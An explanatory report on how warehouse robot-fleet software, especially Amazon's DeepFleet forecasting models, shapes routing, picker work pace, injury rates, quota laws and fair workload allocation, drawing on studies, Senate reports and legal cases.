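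Amazon's newest work instead treats routing as a problem of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible (Khan, *Lazy gas, hot gas, and a thousand robots*, 2026). A Schrödinger bridge, which adds some randomness to the movement, makes the problem easier to solve approximately. According to Khan, this allows near-optimal routing at the scale of a fulfillment center.

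*Optimal and Scalable MAPF via Multi-Marginal Optimal Transport and Schrödinger Bridges* (2026) uses the same tools. In one example, 80 robots must reach 80 targets on a 40-by-40 grid. The method first computes a solution with some randomness, which shows how likely robots are to use each link between squares. It then looks for exact paths using only the most likely links. Keeping 32.4% of the links was enough to reach the lowest possible cost. With much more randomness and half as many rounds of computation, the method needed 42.7%. Because the method minimizes a stated cost, a designer can change the fleet's priorities by changing that cost.

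Outside Amazon, *GRAND* (2025) describes learned methods for assigning warehouse tasks as comparatively rare. In the League of Robot Runners, a strategy based on predicting congestion was a runner-up, while the winning 2024 scheduler used refined greedy priorities. Forecasting is therefore competitive for assigning tasks, but simpler rules can beat it.

### What the training rewards

The robot-centric model learned by behavior cloning, which means imitating recorded actions. Its training minimizes

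L = −Σ log p(a | recent history),

where a is the action a robot actually took, p is the probability that the model gave to that action, and the sum runs over all robots and steps.

Suppose 100 robots reach the same junction in the same situation, and 80 turn left while 20 turn right. The model minimizes its loss, at about 0.5 per robot, by predicting left with 80% probability. If it instead predicts right with 99% probability, the loss rises to about 3.7, even if turning right is quicker. Training therefore favors whatever the robots usually did.

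The robot-centric design resembles a decision transformer, a type of model that normally takes a desired future reward as one of its inputs. A user can use this input to request better behavior than the average in the model's training data. Amazon Robotics left that input out, so the model has no setting for throughput, safety or fairness.

DeepFleet's forecasts reflect the priorities of the software that ran the warehouses when Amazon recorded the data. That software has changed over time. *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers* (Allgor, Cezik and Chen, 2023) describes one redesign, meant to help people and robots work together effectively. According to Amazon's earlier article on congestion, its path planner at the time considered each robot without accounting for interactions between robots. If the DeepFleet records include traffic from that planner, the models learned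 from jams that a better planner would have avoided.

Earlier decisions about which orders to serve also affect what the records contain. The models take each robot's goal as an input, so they can forecast traffic for goals that a new planner chooses. But if the old software rarely sent robots to distant shelves during busy hours, the records contain few examples of the traffic that a fairer plan would create there.

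Serious jams are probably also rare in the data. On Yu and Wolf's simulated floors, fewer than 3% of locations had any delay in a given time window, and their network tended to underestimate the longest delays. A model trained on a well-run fleet may be least reliable just before a deadlock, when a warning would be most useful.

### When the fleet acts on the forecast

A traffic forecast can become wrong because robots respond to it. Suppose 40 robots plan to use aisle A and 10 plan to use aisle B, and each robot's delay in seconds equals the number of robots in its aisle. The forecast delay is 40 seconds in A and 10 in B, for an average of 34 seconds per robot. If all 40 robots switch from A to B, every robot is delayed 50 seconds, but if only 15 switch, the delay is 25 seconds in both aisles.

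This is an inference about DeepFleet, since its published tests compare forecasts with recorded traffic that the forecasts could not have influenced. The seven test floors were new to the models, but Amazon's existing software was still directing the robots. The tests therefore show that the models can handle an unfamiliar layout, but not whether they can handle an unfamiliar planner. Similarly, average speed on the simulated highway was a good guide to commute time until a controller started optimizing for speed.

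Yu and Wolf's result is evidence against the most pessimistic version of this argument. They trained their network on traffic from one planner, used it in another, and throughput still rose. Their network takes the robots' current planned paths as input, so if some robots switch to aisle B, the next forecast can account for the switch. The two planners were also similar, since both searched for each robot's quickest path and differed only in their delay estimates. Yu and Wolf didn't report separately how accurate the forecasts were once robots were following them.

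A planner can also reduce the risk by treating forecasts as uncertain. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Assignment Under Distribution Shifts* (2026) found that forecasts of future requests help only if the planner doesn't commit too heavily to them. Sending idle robots straight to predicted requests worked worse than sampling several possible futures and estimating how each assignment would affect the schedule.

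A new objective could change traffic more than a new path planner would. If an operator decides to keep robots farther from people or to guarantee a maximum wait for every order, the traffic may look unlike anything in the records. The warehouse planners that coding agents tuned to a balanced flow of goods lost most of their advantage when outbound orders dominated. A forecasting model could fail in a similar way. Amazon could retrain it on the new traffic, but only after the fleet had run under the new objective for a while, in a warehouse or a simulator.

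Amazon would answer much of this by saying that prediction is only the first stage of training. The DeepFleet team mentions reinforcement learning as one way to adapt such models later, and describes congestion delay as a stand-in for the operational measures it eventually wants to optimize. Somebody would then have to choose an objective, and congestion delay would be a risky choice because a robot can reduce it by taking a slower route. Suppose a direct trip takes 60 seconds of free driving plus 20 seconds of delay, so the robot loses 25% of its time to other robots. A detour with 90 seconds of free driving and 5 seconds of delay lowers that share to about 5%, but the trip takes 15 seconds longer.

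### What travel time leaves out

Total travel time would rule out that detour, but it doesn't account for orders that are abandoned or left waiting. In the near-and-far example, the robot drives for 1 minute per order if it serves only near orders, and an average of 1.15 minutes if it also serves two far orders in the hour. Abandoning the far orders would therefore cut average travel time by 13%. Nothing suggests that Amazon did this, but a 10% improvement in travel time is hard to interpret without knowing whether the mix of orders stayed the same and how long the slowest ones waited.

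Averages can also hide rare failures. Congestion or a collision can force a company to shut down an entire warehouse for hours while staff fix the problem, according to an MIT News report on another learned system for warehouse traffic. A planner that saves a few seconds on every trip but causes one more shutdown a month might still have a better average travel time, particularly if the average covers only completed trips.

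Travel time also does not measure effects on the people at the workstations. If robots bring shelves sooner, workers may have less time between shelves, and the travel time figure would not reflect the extra work or any resulting injuries.

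## Injuries, work pace and quota laws in robotic warehouses

In Amazon's robotic warehouses, workers called pickers stand at stations while robots bring them tall shelves, one after another. The picker takes the ordered item from the shelf, turns and puts it in a bin. Pickers no longer make long walks between shelves, but they have also lost the pauses that walking gave them between lifts. The software that schedules the robots therefore now helps determine how often a picker bends, reaches and turns. The dispute over whether this injures people has reached the US Senate, a state appeals board and several legislatures.

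### From shelf arrivals to work pace

Suppose a picker needs 10 seconds to take one item from each shelf, then waits 4 seconds for the next shelf. The picker handles 257 items an hour. If better routing cuts the wait to 1 second, the rate rises to 327 items an hour, although the picker's hands move no faster. Over nine working hours, that is about 2,950 picks instead of 2,310. An operator who measures only throughput would count the whole change as a gain.

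Planning models often can't show how the pace of work affects people, because they assume that the work at a station takes a fixed time, as Tang and colleagues did in their simulated warehouse. Workers in such a model never tire, so it shows no harm from removing every pause.

*The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a Senate HELP Committee report by the staff of Senator Bernie Sanders, then the committee's chair, includes accounts of the pace at warehouse stations. Pickers at robotic sites reported targets of up to 450 items an hour, or one every 8 seconds. At some stations, a timer on the screen restarts with every scan. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less, and time spent stretching or in the restroom counted against that average.

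Amazon denies that it has fixed quotas and says it bases its expectations on what the team at a site achieves in a given week, adjusted for factors such as the season. That should keep the target within most workers' reach. But if shelves arrive sooner and most pickers speed up, the target also rises, without any manager changing it. The Senate HELP Committee describes automatic warnings to the slowest 5% of workers in some jobs. In October 2020, those warnings went only to people working at less than half the expected rate.

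### Which warehouses to compare with Amazon's

Most of the argument about injuries uses the recordable injury rate, which is the number of work injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year that lead to days off, restricted duties or treatment beyond first aid. The Senate HELP Committee calculated Amazon's rate from the company's filings and compared it with the national rate for large warehouses, the benchmark Amazon prefers.

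| Year | Amazon's warehouses | All US warehouses with 1,000 or more workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon points out that its US injury rate fell by 28% from 2019 to 2023, and that its rate of injuries causing missed work fell by 75%. The 28% figure depends heavily on the starting year. Amazon's warehouse rate was 24% higher in 2019 than in 2017, so the fall from 2017 to 2023 is only about 10%. Nearly all the improvement since 2019 came in the first year, and the 2023 rate was almost the same as the 2020 rate.

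The committee prefers to compare Amazon with all warehouses, because only 168 of the company's 419 warehouses had more than 1,000 workers. It reported that Amazon's injury rate in 2023 was 31% above the average for all warehouses, though the rates it gives (6.54 and 4.8) imply 36%. Amazon's rate was nearly double the rate at warehouses it doesn't run. Amazon replies that large warehouses are the right comparison, because the buildings it included have 1,400 employees on average. Both sets of figures on building size can be correct, since a few very large buildings can raise the average.

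A bigger problem with Amazon's choice is that the company employs nearly 80% of the people who work in US warehouses of that size, so it is mostly comparing itself with itself. The committee's figures also don't fit together perfectly. If Amazon's large warehouses had the company's overall rate of 6.54, other companies' large warehouses would need a rate below 1 to bring the average down to 5.4. Either Amazon's larger sites are safer than its smaller ones, or the filings and the national survey don't match. A comparison with other companies' large warehouses would be fairer than either side's choice, but the committee's figure for non-Amazon warehouses covers all sizes.

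Some injuries may also be missing from the rates. The committee accuses Amazon's first-aid clinics of delaying referrals to doctors, which can keep an injury off the record. Amazon denies this and says federal inspectors found only small clerical errors in its records. In its reply, Amazon also calls its heat protections industry-leading, says the games on workers' screens are voluntary, and cites a lower injury rate in its courier business than the industry's (6.3 compared with 9.7 in 2023).

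Injury rates rise when orders do. An internal graph in the Senate HELP Committee's *Peak Seasons, Peak Injuries* (2024) shows that during the 2019 Prime Day sale, the recordable injury rate was above 10 per 100 workers and the rate for all injuries, including minor ones, was just under 45. The committee describes the second figure as almost half of Amazon's warehouse workers, which is misleading if the weekly rates are annualized, as such rates normally are. An annual rate of 45 per 100 means that a little under 1 in 100 workers got hurt that week, which is still high.

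The newest national figures are more encouraging. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private industry nonfatal workplace injuries and illness down in 2025* records a third consecutive annual fall, and Claims Journal's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries, Illnesses Fell to Lowest Level Since 2003* (2026) puts the 2025 total at its lowest in more than 20 years. But those totals cover all private employers, most of whom don't run warehouses, so they don't show how robots affect warehouse injuries.

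### A limit on picks from robotic shelves

Around 2021, in a project called Elderwand, Amazon staff estimated how many picks a person at a robotic station could make in a ten-hour shift before lower-back strain exceeded a recommended level. According to the Senate HELP Committee, their upper limit was 1,940, or one pick every 16.7 seconds, excluding breaks. Pickers averaged 2,398, or one every 13.5 seconds, and the number exceeded 3,000 at some sites.

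The team estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, tendons, nerves and joints) by 19.1%. This looks optimistic, because the team also estimated that every extra 100 picks per shift raises injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%, which implies that the limit would lower risk by only 3% or 4%. The team probably got the higher figure by assuming that risk falls in proportion to picks, since going from 2,398 picks to 1,940 is also a 19.1% cut.

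Software would enforce the limit by giving a fast picker no more tasks until the picker had taken a break. Amazon approved a small trial to see whether this would disrupt operations, with too few people to measure any effect on injuries. Amazon says the trial showed that the intervention was ineffective. One of its witnesses testified that the software sampled people's work in a way that could not enforce the limit. That is a reason to fix the software, but it is hardly evidence that fewer picks would not reduce injuries.

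The limit may also work better as a constraint in the fleet optimizer than as a break on the picker's screen. If the robots' schedule doesn't account for the break, they will keep bringing shelves to a station that has stopped taking them. An optimizer with a limit of, say, 216 picks an hour at any station could send the shelves later or to another picker.

### Project Soteria

Amazon's larger internal study, Project Soteria, examined why total injury rates at its warehouses unexpectedly fell 40% below their 2019 level when the pandemic started in 2020. It tested 42 possible factors using more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. The Senate HELP Committee obtained some of the study's reports but not the underlying data.

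Soteria's team found that injury risk rose with the pace of work and with the weight people lifted. In some facilities, a worker's risk doubled after a first warning for slowness. Workers were 15% less likely to report an injury for each additional 15 hours of flexible time off. Amazon had paused speed-related warnings and loosened its time-off rules early in the pandemic, and the team wanted to keep both changes. Senior leaders refused and asked for proposals that would reduce injuries without hurting productivity or on-time delivery.

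The team then turned the question into a constrained optimization, much like those that fleet planners solve:

maximize r subject to p(r, x) ≤ p₀,

where r is the work rate, x stands for other policies such as staffing and time off, p is the likelihood of injury and p₀ is a ceiling. For pickers at robotic sites, the team looked for the highest rate that would leave injuries unchanged, and got 341 items an hour in place of 282. Reaching it would have required full staffing and more than 600% more unpaid time off. It would also have required many more disciplinary warnings, which is odd, since the same team had linked warnings to injuries. The committee found no sign that Amazon adopted the plan.

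When p₀ is set at the current level, this method allows faster work after every safety improvement, so injuries don't fall. With a lower p₀, the same calculation could be used to reduce injuries. An operator who writes "no increase in injuries" into an objective is accepting the current level.

Soteria also tested job rotation at a warehouse in Washington State from April to June 2021. Musculoskeletal disorders fell by half when pickers spent at least a quarter of the shift on another job. Pick rates dropped from 300 to 260 an hour at first, but by the end of the pilot they were higher than at the start. One short pilot can't establish much, but it suggests that the trade-off between pace and injuries isn't fixed.

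In 2022 the team proposed a change to the robots, known as pod gapping, which would leave 10 to 15 seconds before the next shelf arrived. The loss of output depends on how many items each shelf supplies. Suppose shelves arrive back to back and each pick takes 13.5 seconds. With one item per shelf, a 10-second gap lowers output from 267 items an hour to 153, or by 43%. With four items per shelf, it falls to 225, or by 16%, which is close to Elderwand's limit. A fleet optimizer that chose shelves holding several of the waiting items could therefore allow longer pauses with much less loss of output.

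### The team that rejected Soteria

Amazon asked a second group, Core AI, to audit Soteria's work. Core AI's economists and engineers disputed that a faster pace causes injuries. In the data they analyzed, people who averaged 250 units an hour had nearly half the injury rate of people who averaged 100. They suggested that slower workers were already more prone to injury, which they called "frailty". They also advised against the pod-gapping pilot, and Amazon dropped it.

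A faster pace could still cause injuries even though fast workers were found to get hurt less. Suppose strong workers pick 250 items an hour and 2 in 100 get hurt each year, while weaker workers pick 150 and 5 in 100 get hurt. If the warehouse speeds everyone up by 50 items an hour, those rates might rise to 3 and 7 in 100. The faster group would still have the lower injury rate, even though the change had hurt people in both groups.

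Core AI acknowledged much of this in its own report. The team lacked data on the rates workers were told to reach and could not track individual workers over time. Someone who slowed down because of a sore shoulder and reported the injury later would have counted as a slow worker who got hurt.

Soteria's evidence has similar weaknesses. Many things changed in spring 2020, and workers already in pain may have been the ones warned for slowness. Austin Nichols, a Core AI economist, testified that Soteria had not controlled for such factors, and rejected its conclusion that pausing discipline had reduced injuries. A third internal analysis, which also had few controls, found a strong correlation between injuries and productivity at robotic sites but weak or no correlation at several other types of site.

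Amazon could have learned more from the cancelled pilot than from any of these analyses. If it had added the gap only at randomly chosen stations, it could have compared injuries there with injuries at the other stations without guessing which workers were frail.

### Amazon's wider reply and the Washington case

Amazon calls the Soteria study outdated and inaccurate and says the company never used it. Amazon also argues that the committee's theory is wrong, because deliveries have become faster over five years while injury rates have fallen. It attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers and removing steps. That explanation is plausible, but it concerns the time from order to doorstep, which can fall without anyone picking faster. The trend is therefore weak evidence about the pace of work at a station.

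Amazon's objection to the committee's witnesses is stronger. The staff interviewed 135 workers out of more than 800,000, and people who contact a Senate inquiry are unlikely to be typical. Spencer (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, dismisses the report as a partisan attack that relies mainly on individual interviews. However, the internal studies don't depend on those interviews. Amazon partly determined which documents the committee saw, since the committee says the company withheld most of what it asked for. O'Donovan and Gurley report in *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data* that the committee didn't use its subpoena power because of political obstacles.

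Amazon's reply gives one example of how an employer can build safety into the software. The company says its algorithms now direct people to pick and stow between mid-thigh and shoulder height, which reduced the cumulative forces on the lower back by 5% on average and on the shoulder by 7%. This changes which shelf positions people use without slowing them down or changing the number of repetitions.

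Amazon's strongest point is that in July 2024, after a yearlong hearing, Judge Stephen Pfeifer dismissed Washington State's citations against its warehouses in DuPont, Kent and Sumner (Insurance Journal, 2024). The state's labor department had alleged that rapid, repetitive work there put people at risk. The judge found Amazon's safety programs robust and the state's evidence unpersuasive, according to Washington Retail's *Judge clears Amazon in high-profile warehouse safety probe* (2024).

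The state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals upheld the dismissal that October. Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reports that the department planned to take the case to superior court. The ruling means the state failed to prove its case about particular jobs at three sites. It carries weight because the judge heard the criticism of Soteria from witnesses under oath, but it doesn't prove that the pace was safe.

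### Fewer severe injuries and more minor ones

George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) describes a study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, researchers outside Amazon who tried to isolate the effect of the company's robots on injuries. They used yearly injury records from 141 Amazon fulfillment centers between 2016 and 2020. Robotic automation was associated with 40% fewer severe injuries, which caused a worker to miss days of work, and 77% more non-severe injuries, which did not.

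Amazon can cite the first number and its critics the second. Which one dominates the total depends on the starting mix. If s is the share of injuries that were severe before the robots came, the total changes by

−0.40s + 0.77(1 − s).

This is positive whenever s is below about 66%. In a warehouse with four severe and four non-severe injuries per 100 workers, the total would rise from 8 to about 9.5 injuries per 100 workers. With six severe and two non-severe, it would fall from 8 to about 7.1. A simple count also gives a broken leg and a sore wrist equal weight, which few people would accept.

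The pattern makes sense if robots take over the climbing and heavy hauling but leave people with a faster, narrower job. Burtch and colleagues also analyzed Amazon workers' Reddit posts. According to a Chinese summary, IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026), workers described robotic sites as physically easier but more mentally draining because of the repetition and pace.

Simpler comparisons of injury rates at Amazon's robotic and other sites contradict one another. OnLabor cites a union coalition's finding that robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, 54% more than other Amazon sites. Engadget reports that the investigative outlet Reveal found a similar gap of 50% for 2016 to 2019. Amazon says that its robotic sites had lower rates than its other sites in 2022, both for recordable injuries and for those causing missed work.

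Part of the conflict comes from different definitions of a serious injury. The union coalition includes injuries that put someone on lighter duties, whereas Burtch and colleagues call an injury severe only if the person missed work. They would count a picker who spends a month on light duty with a strained shoulder as a non-severe case. An employer can therefore reduce its count of severe injuries by offering light duty instead of days off. If robotic warehouses did that more often, some of the 40% fall would reflect how managers handled injuries rather than how badly people were hurt.

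The study's estimates are the best available, but its data stop in 2020, so they describe an earlier generation of warehouses. Amazon has since redesigned some stations and added many more robots. In IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026), an expert warns that the robots could dictate the pace of work.

### California's quota law as a set of constraints

Some US states now limit the quotas employers may set for warehouse workers, regardless of the effect on throughput. California's law, AB 701, took effect in January 2022 and became a model for the others.

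| Part of AB 701 | Rule |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse, or 1,000 across their warehouses in California |
| Definition | A quota is a required speed or amount of work in a set period, with possible discipline for missing it |
| Notice | The employer must give each worker a written description of every quota and the possible penalties |
| Limit | No quota may prevent meal or rest breaks, bathroom trips (including the walk) or compliance with safety law |
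| Discipline | The employer may not punish a worker for missing an undisclosed quota or one that prevents those breaks, trips or safety steps |
| Safety time | Time spent following safety rules counts as productive |
| Records | Workers who suspect a violation may request their last 90 days of speed data, and the employer has 21 days to supply them |
| Retaliation | The law presumes retaliation if discipline follows within 90 days of a complaint or of the year's first request |
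| Investigation | At 1.5 times the industry's injury rate, the Labor Commissioner must decide whether to investigate |
| Lawsuits | Workers may ask a court to order compliance |

The limit on quotas can be written as a formula. If T is the time at the station, b the time for breaks and bathroom trips, s the time for safety steps such as fetching a stool, and c the time one pick takes when done safely, then a lawful quota q must satisfy

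q ≤ (T − b − s)/c.

The ceiling is 2,222 picks for 540 minutes at the station, with 40 minutes for b and s together and 13.5 seconds per pick. It falls to about 1,800 at the 16.7 seconds per pick implied by Elderwand's limit. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on c, the time per pick, which AB 701 does not specify.

California's ergonomics standard also helps a little. Once two people doing identical work have had repetitive-motion injuries diagnosed within a year, the employer must address the cause and consider measures such as job rotation, breaks and work pacing. A quota that prevented those measures would also violate AB 701.

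### Does a limit on quotas limit the robots?

Under AB 701, a required work pace counts as a quota only if workers can be punished for missing it. If shelves arrive every 11 seconds and the employer disciplines pickers who fall behind, the pace of arrivals is at least part of a quota. If the employer never disciplines anyone, the same pace falls outside the definition, though pickers may still hurry when they see robots waiting.

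California fined Amazon $5.9 million under this law in June 2024, as O'Donovan and Gurley report. The case concerned missing written notices at two warehouses. Amazon appealed, arguing that it had no fixed quota and compared workers with their peers. The law's definition is weak on this point, because nobody writes down in advance a target derived from everyone's recent speed. Even if the state wins, the notice requirement lets an employer keep the same pace as long as it tells workers what the pace is.

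New York's quota law, which took effect in June 2023, also lets workers request combined speed data for people in similar jobs. This would help them see whether a whole team had sped up after a software change. Minnesota's law followed in August 2023 and covers employers with 250 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. Its definition of a quota includes systems that sort a worker's day into time on and off task. Its injury trigger is stricter than California's, since the state must open an investigation when a site or employer has an injury rate 30% above the industry average. Amazon's national rate for 2023 was 36% above the average, which would exceed Minnesota's threshold but not California's.

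Because injury triggers of this kind use recordable injuries as a proxy, an employer can stay below the threshold by preventing injuries or by recording fewer of them.

New York has since gone beyond quotas. Its Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act, in force since June 2025, requires covered employers to have jobs evaluated for musculoskeletal injury risks, including a rapid pace, and to correct those risks. Minnesota requires large warehouses to run ergonomics programs. Such rules address robots more directly than a quota law does, because they apply whether the pace is set by a manager, a timer or shelves brought by robots. Enforcement in New York is recent. Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* describes how union members at an Amazon warehouse in the state won a state investigation into safety.

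The Senate HELP Committee recommended the Warehouse Worker Protection Act, which would combine a quota law with a national ergonomics standard, but Congress did not pass it before that session ended. The ergonomics standard is the part that could constrain a fleet optimizer, for example by setting a minimum gap between shelves or a maximum number of picks per shift.

### European rules on software that allocates work

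The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies workplace AI systems as high-risk if they allocate tasks based on a person's behavior or traits, or monitor and evaluate workers' performance. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks to health and safety, and employers must inform workers and arrange human oversight.

Whether a fleet optimizer falls into this category depends on its inputs. An optimizer that sends each shelf to the station with the shortest queue, regardless of who works there, is probably outside it. One that learns each picker's speed and sends more shelves to the faster pickers is probably inside. This distinction is awkward for safety because a planner that ignores individuals can still set an exhausting pace for everyone, and slowing down for a tired worker requires monitoring that worker.

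The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for this category.

A separate EU directive on platform work, which member states had to turn into national law by December 2, 2026, bars platforms from using automated systems that put undue pressure on workers. It covers people who get their work through digital platforms, such as many delivery couriers, but not ordinary warehouse employees.

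Older European law comes closer to addressing how robots set the pace of work. The 2006 Machinery Directive requires manufacturers to reduce fatigue and stress as far as possible, and avoiding "a machine-determined work rate" is one of the principles they must consider. The regulation that replaces it in January 2027 keeps that principle. EU workplace safety law also requires employers to adapt work to the individual and to ease work at a predetermined rate. These duties are general and set no numerical limits, so a designer would still have to choose the time between shelf arrivals. But unlike AB 701, they apply even if no worker faces discipline for falling behind.

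## Sharing workload fairly among human pickers who work with robots

Quota laws limit what an employer may demand, but they don't specify how software should divide heavy work among people. Designers can address this by including the workers' burden in the objective. Smit, Bukhsh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Efficient and Fair Policies for Uncertainty-Aware Collaborative Human-Robot Order Picking*, trained a controller to finish orders quickly while giving human pickers similar amounts to lift. In a small simulated warehouse, it reduced the differences in lifted weight by 79% and took 7% longer than a controller trained only for speed. They describe their study as the first to optimize both speed and fairness in this kind of warehouse, and its results are best treated as preliminary.

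### Who goes to which robot

Unlike the pickers at Amazon's stations, these pickers walk. Each robot drives through the aisles with a list of 15 to 25 stops. At each stop, it waits for a picker to arrive, take the goods off the shelf and load them. The robot then drives on, and the picker needs a new destination.

The controller decides only where to send that picker. It can choose any robot's current or next stop, unless another picker is already on the way there. Fixed rules determine the robots' routes and lists.

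Smit and colleagues built the simulation from a grocery distribution center's records. Walking speeds and picking times vary at random, and about once every 50 picks, something delays a picker for a minute. A box of crisps may weigh 1 kilogram and a pack of drinks 10 or 15, so two people with the same number of picks can lift very different loads. Smit and colleagues therefore define a picker's workload Wₖ as the total weight that person has lifted. They measure unfairness as the standard deviation σ of these totals, much as Athalye and colleagues did with the speeds of traffic lanes.

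### Learning several trade-offs at once

The controller receives two rewards. One subtracts a point for every second that passes. The other, the fairness reward, is the fall in σ since the previous decision, which is negative if the latest pick made the loads less equal. Ignoring the discounting of later rewards in training, the fairness rewards over a whole run add up to minus the final σ. An exhausting half hour for a picker therefore doesn't reduce their sum if the loads even out afterwards. The faster runs last about two and a half hours, so the results don't show how equal the loads would be after a full shift.

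As the video-game experiments showed, a designer who picks one weight for each reward can easily pick badly. Smit and colleagues instead search for a set of controllers with different balances between speed and fairness:

1. Train six controllers, with weights spread evenly between speed and fairness.
2. Save versions of each controller during training and record how fast and how fair they are.
3. For each saved version, predict how further training with other weights would change its results.
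4. Continue training the versions and weights that should most improve the available choices, then repeat from step 2.
5. Keep the controllers that no other controller beats on both measures.

This produced six controllers for the small warehouse, eight for the medium one and six for the large one. A manager could compare their actual times and workloads and choose one, without guessing what a weight of 0.3 would do.

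### How much speed fairness cost

The study compares these controllers with two simple rules. One is nearest-first, applied here to pickers instead of robots. The other is the current method of the study's industrial partner, Vanderlande, which makes warehouse systems. Under this rule, a picker checks up to 10 locations ahead or behind in the aisle for a waiting robot. When the picker reaches the end of the aisle, they move to one that is close or has many robots waiting. Neither rule accounts for weight.

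The small warehouse has 10 pickers and 25 robots, and the large one has 30 pickers and 90 robots. Each figure is an average over 100 runs.

| Method | Small: time, seconds | Small: spread (σ), kg | Large: time, seconds | Large: spread (σ), kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderlande's rule | 10,087 | 442 | 9,569 | 472 |
| Nearest-first | 10,619 | 278 | 9,823 | 253 |
| Trained for speed only | 8,586 | 308 | 6,540 | 228 |
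| Trained for fairness only | 19,962 | 61 | 21,525 | 51 |
| Balanced, trained in the same warehouse | 9,164 | 66 | 8,296 | 76 |
| Balanced, trained in the small warehouse | 9,164 | 66 | 7,302 | 85 |

In the small warehouse, the balanced controller was nearly as fair as the one trained only for fairness and took less than half the time. Fairness seems to add much more time in the large warehouse. The balanced controller trained there reduced the spread by 67% compared with the speed-only controller, but took 27% longer.

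Much of that slowdown probably comes from imperfect training. When Smit and colleagues ran the small warehouse's balanced controller in the large one, it reduced the spread by 63% and took only 12% longer than the speed-only controller. Loads in the large warehouse can therefore be nearly as equal with less than half the apparent slowdown, and a better training method might reduce it further. Training was also unreliable for the medium warehouse, where one of the eight controllers they kept was both slower and less fair than the speed-only controller.

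The balanced controllers improved both speed and fairness compared with Vanderlande's rule. For example, the one trained in the small warehouse finished 9% sooner there, with 85% less spread. The speed-only controller was even faster, so fairness still meant giving up some speed. But the existing rule left room for improvement, which the operator could take as speed, fairness or some of each.

### Equal loads can all be too heavy

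Suppose three pickers lift 4, 5 and 6 tonnes in a shift, and after a software change they each lift 6 tonnes. Output rises by 20% and the standard deviation of their loads falls from about 0.8 tonnes to zero, so the change scores better on both parts of an objective that combines speed and equality. But two pickers lift more than before, and nobody lifts less. If the safe limit were 5.5 tonnes, one picker exceeded it before the change and all three exceed it now.

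Dividing the work differently can't solve this. The three pickers lift 18 tonnes in total, so at least one must lift 6 tonnes or more. In general, K pickers can all stay within a limit L only if the total load is at most K × L, which is 16.5 tonnes here. The operator would have to leave 1.5 tonnes for another shift or add a fourth picker, which would lower the average to 4.5 tonnes.

A limit doesn't guarantee equality either. On a quiet day with 12 tonnes to lift, a limit of 5.5 tonnes would allow three pickers to lift 5.5, 5.5 and 1 tonnes. An operator who wants both equal and safe loads has to specify both.

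The simulations raise the same concern. In the largest warehouse, with 60 pickers, one controller finished in 24% less time than Vanderlande's rule and reduced the spread in workload by 92%. Since the pickers moved the same amount of goods in less time, they lifted about 31% more per hour on average. Their daily load stays the same if they rest for the time saved, but if the operator fills that time with more orders, a picker who used to lift 5 tonnes a shift will lift about 6.5. Smit and colleagues report the spread but not the average or heaviest load, so their results don't show whether anyone lifted too much.

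### Starting with the heaviest load

Another fairness criterion, leximax, would rule out the change from 4, 5 and 6 tonnes to 6 each. It compares the largest loads first and, if they are equal, the second largest. Both divisions have a largest load of 6 tonnes, but the second-largest load is 5 tonnes in the unequal division and 6 in the equal one, so leximax ranks the unequal division as better. It sets no limit on the loads, though, and would allow 9 tonnes each if every alternative were worse.

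*Investigation of MAPF Problem Considering Fairness and Worst Case* (Matsui, 2025) applies leximax to robot routes. Matsui mentions human workload as something the criterion could balance, but the experiments contain only robots, on grids of fewer than 70 squares. Each square has a penalty, which is added to a robot's total for every step it spends there. One version of the planner compares the robots' totals, and the other compares the penalties of the individual squares they use, which could represent the burden on a person or facility at each location.

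Matsui measured inequality with the Theil index, which is zero when all costs are equal. In these tests, the cost of a square ranged from 1 to 10.

| Fairness among | Test | Total cost: lowest-total plan → leximax | Theil index: lowest-total plan → leximax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Warehouse, 8 robots | 272.8 → 277.5 | 0.073 → 0.067 |
| Locations | Open floor, 12 robots | 450 → 501 | 0.195 → 0.167 |
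| Locations | Warehouse, 6 robots | 198.5 → 219.6 | 0.167 → 0.177 |

Among robots, leximax reduced inequality a little and raised total cost by 1.7%. Most of this gain in equality came from improving the worst robot's route, since a planner that minimized only the highest cost reached an inequality index of 0.068. The version for locations is closer to human workload but worked less well. It raised total cost by about 11% in both tests and made inequality slightly worse in the warehouse.

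The version for locations is hard to search because it ranks any number of small costs ahead of one larger cost. For example, if a robot has to cross a square of cost 2 to reach its goal, moving back and forth forever between two squares of cost 1 ranks ahead of reaching the goal. Matsui prevented this by limiting the length of each route, but the limits sometimes stopped robots from making useful detours.

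For the same reason, this version would be a poor measure of a picker's workload. Twenty visits to one picker's station at a cost of 1 each would rank ahead of a single visit to another station at a cost of 2. A designer could avoid this by adding up each person's burden, as Smit and colleagues do, and then applying leximax to the totals.

### Loads at a Portuguese food retailer

Pickers' workloads can be very unequal in real warehouses. *Enhancing Human–System Interaction in Order Picking Through Ergonomics-Based Decision Support* (Gaboleiro, Nunes and Gomes, 2026) examined a week of work by 18 pickers in a Portuguese retailer's three warehouses. The pickers, who used electric pallet trucks and worked without robots, handled about 6,500 kg a day on average, but one averaged 2,660 kg and another 13,770 kg.

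The range may not be typical, because the sample deliberately included slow, medium and fast pickers. The company also pays bonuses for speed, so some people may have lifted more because they chose to work faster. But its software assigned tasks to whoever was free, without accounting for how much that person had already lifted.

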